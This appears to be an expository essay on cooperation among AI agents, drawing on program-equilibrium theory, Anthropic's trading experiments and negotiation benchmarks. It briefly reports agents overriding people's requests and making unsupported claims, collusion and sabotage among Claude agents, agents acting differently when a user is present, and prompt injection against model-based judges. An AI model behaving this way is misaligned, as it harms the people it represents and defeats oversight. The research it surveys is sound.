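Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use the language model o4-mini to write a reply to a particular program. The model receives the opponent's code, then revises its reply in response to error messages and game results. The players take turns doing this, and the method keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

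In three simple games where both players always receive the same payoff, the language models reached the best outcome immediately or after one revision. In one of these games, each player gets 11 if both choose the first action, but each loses 30 if one picks the second action instead. In a harder task, two players had to collect food together on a grid. Some attempts came close to the best known result, but average performance fluctuated and later fell, and some programs crashed.

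The players had no reason to deceive or exploit each other in any of these tasks. Lin and colleagues note that exchanging complete code makes sense in fully cooperative settings, or when one person controls both sides of a zero-sum game.

The model reads the other program's code while it writes the reply, but the finished programs don't read each other's code either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a program that can't react to code is to defect, so the same procedure would lead to mutual defection. For cooperation to survive, at least one program would have to respond to the other's code during the match.

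### Agents that trade for people

Agents that trade for people usually know much less about each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in a Slack channel, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Each agent followed instructions based on a short interview and completed its deals without consulting the employee it represented. The agents saw one another's posts and offers, but not one another's instructions.

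Anthropic ran the same market four times, twice with only its strongest model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and twice with a mix of Opus and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold one broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. People rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

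Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the idea with books and again found that the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly predicted which of two books its owner would prefer 61% of the time. Most of the market's shortcomings came from the agents' limited information about their owners, not from how they traded. Theories of program games usually avoid this problem by assuming that a program has its player's payoffs.

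The participants in both markets were colleagues, and Anthropic notes that it did not make the first market especially adversarial. In an earlier experiment, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees were less considerate and goaded an AI shopkeeper into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

Researchers have built some harsher tests. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes nine simulated markets, including one where either side may misrepresent a product and another with a single seller. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) sets up supply-chain deals with private information. In these deals, game theory predicts when a well-informed buyer should reveal how high demand is.

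Agents can also interfere with each other without being hostile. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested models from three companies on everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or ordering food for a group. In all four settings, groups did worse when each person had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them. When a group order failed, requiring the agents to read their messages before ordering fixed the problem more often than a plain retry did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate among groups of Claude agents.

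| Experiment | What players could learn about each other | Difficult opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Current code, previous programs and results | Agents told to deceive |
| Glass | Full text of the strategy | One strategy that always takes |
| Lin and colleagues | Full code | None, since interests coincided |
| *Project Deal* | Posts and offers | Some agents told to bargain hard |

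### Getting the opponent's real code

Most deployed agents combine a neural network with private instructions and often other software. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights secret. Even if the weights are public, the private instructions can determine whether an agent cooperates.

Owners also have a reason to keep instructions private, because the instructions may include the highest price the owner would pay. In *Project Deal*, one agent announced that it had up to $100 to spend on a bike. A seller who knows this has less reason to accept $65. A player could disclose its instructions on the condition that the other side not use such information, but that requires commitments the other side can verify.

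Published code also has to be the code that runs, since a player who can switch programs undetected has no reason to cooperate. In the experiments, the organisers ensured this by running every program or strategy themselves. Two companies trading over the internet would need another way to verify, before their programs act, that the published code is the code that will run.

### Proving something about a neural network

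Lin and colleagues explain that a program could not simply take another network's weights as input and understand them. The weights may number in the billions, and a network large enough to read them would be harder for the other network to read. Rearranging a network's internal units also changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. A CliqueBot that compared weights would therefore defect against a rearranged copy of its own network, even though the copy behaves identically.

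In principle, one can prove what a network outputs for a given input by writing out the whole calculation. A network with ten billion weights performs roughly 20 billion operations for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore takes about 20 trillion operations, and a proof that lists them is at least that long and gives no more information than running the network would.

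It also wouldn't help two networks whose actions depend on each other. The proof that two FairBots cooperate starts from a rule in each program's code, "cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates". A network's weights contain no such line. A network might have learned to cooperate whenever someone shows it a valid proof, but the argument requires a proof that it always does. Glass considers formal verification hopeless in practice for arbitrary programs written by an adversary.

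### Running a copy of the opponent

Simulating an agent does not require understanding its network, but it requires the same model, instructions and surrounding software. Anthropic could rerun each trading floor in *Project Swap* dozens of times because it controlled all the agents, whereas a competitor would normally have only the messages the other agents sent.

Language models often answer the same request differently each time. The ε-grounded FairBot's guarantee covers such random opponents, as long as they cooperate equally often in simulations and in reality. Clues that distinguish the two can break this condition. For example, a deployed agent may see the date, its search results or replies from its owner. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) studies how a user's presence changes an agent's behaviour in negotiation. If the simulated copy runs without a user, such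 a change could make the simulation misleading even if nobody intended to cheat.

### Keeping bad agents out

Theorists can exclude a program by definition, but the operator of an open market has to recognise it first. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that agents can use to reach a service, pay for it, and check another agent's identity and past behaviour. These checks may let an operator exclude known cheats, but the operator can't tell from a good record what an agent's current program will do. The paper lists no standard for deciding who gets a resource that several agents want.

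A market cannot easily exclude agents that make unconditional demands, because a simple instruction never to accept less than 60% is enough to create one. Such an agent may be honest, but if the other side refuses its demand, both can end up with nothing.

A program that uses a language model to judge its opponent is also vulnerable to prompt injection. The model reads the opponent's text, which may contain instructions meant to influence the verdict. Anthropic lists this as a risk in markets of AI agents. A proof checker doesn't have this weakness, since it accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules.

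### Letting short programs make the deal

A neural network doesn't have to be readable if a readable program makes the decision. A player could submit a bounded FairBot, a short program that cooperates only after checking a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and use a language model to find that proof. If the model suggested a bad proof, the player might miss a chance to cooperate, but the program wouldn't cooperate with a defector.

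Models can already write long formal proofs, and agents built on Claude wrote most of the 159,000-line formalisation of bounded proof search. The program would first try a proof written by a model and then fall back on exhaustive search, because the theorem requires a program that finds every proof within its limit. The exhaustive search would still be impractically slow against DefectBot.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested arrangements that don't require agents to read each other. Six language models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models consistently defected in the one-shot versions. Public mediators and contracts that require payments for certain actions worked best. Cooperation based on repeating the game fell sharply when the agents' partners varied.

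A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who chooses to delegate, following a plan that everyone can see. For example, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. With the usual payoffs, if the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and staying out earns at most 1. If the other player stays out, delegating is the same as defecting. This achieves the same result as two CliqueBots, but the players only have to trust one program and don't need matching texts.

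A contract can change the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 4, and cooperating against a defector earns 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The contract only works if the actions can be observed and the payment enforced, but it works the same way for a person, a short program or a neural network.

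Tewolde and colleagues also applied replicator dynamics to the results and found that cooperation became more common under these arrangements as the better-performing models spread. The models' stated reasons for their choices were mostly self-interested, so the result didn't depend on kindness.

Glass suggests that models that defect against an unknown opponent might cooperate if they could read its strategy. The dictator tournament doesn't test this, because its models had nothing to gain and applied strategies that others had written. The experiments with mediators and contracts provide more direct evidence, because the models in them chose their own actions.

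This approach suits deals whose terms a program can check and carry out, such as a payment on a fixed date. It is less useful for disputes such as whether a bike was in good condition. The agents must also agree on a contract first. A contract that pays each side 3 and one that pays 4 and 2 can be equally easy to read, and the results of *Project Deal* suggest that the owner of the stronger model would more often get the 4.
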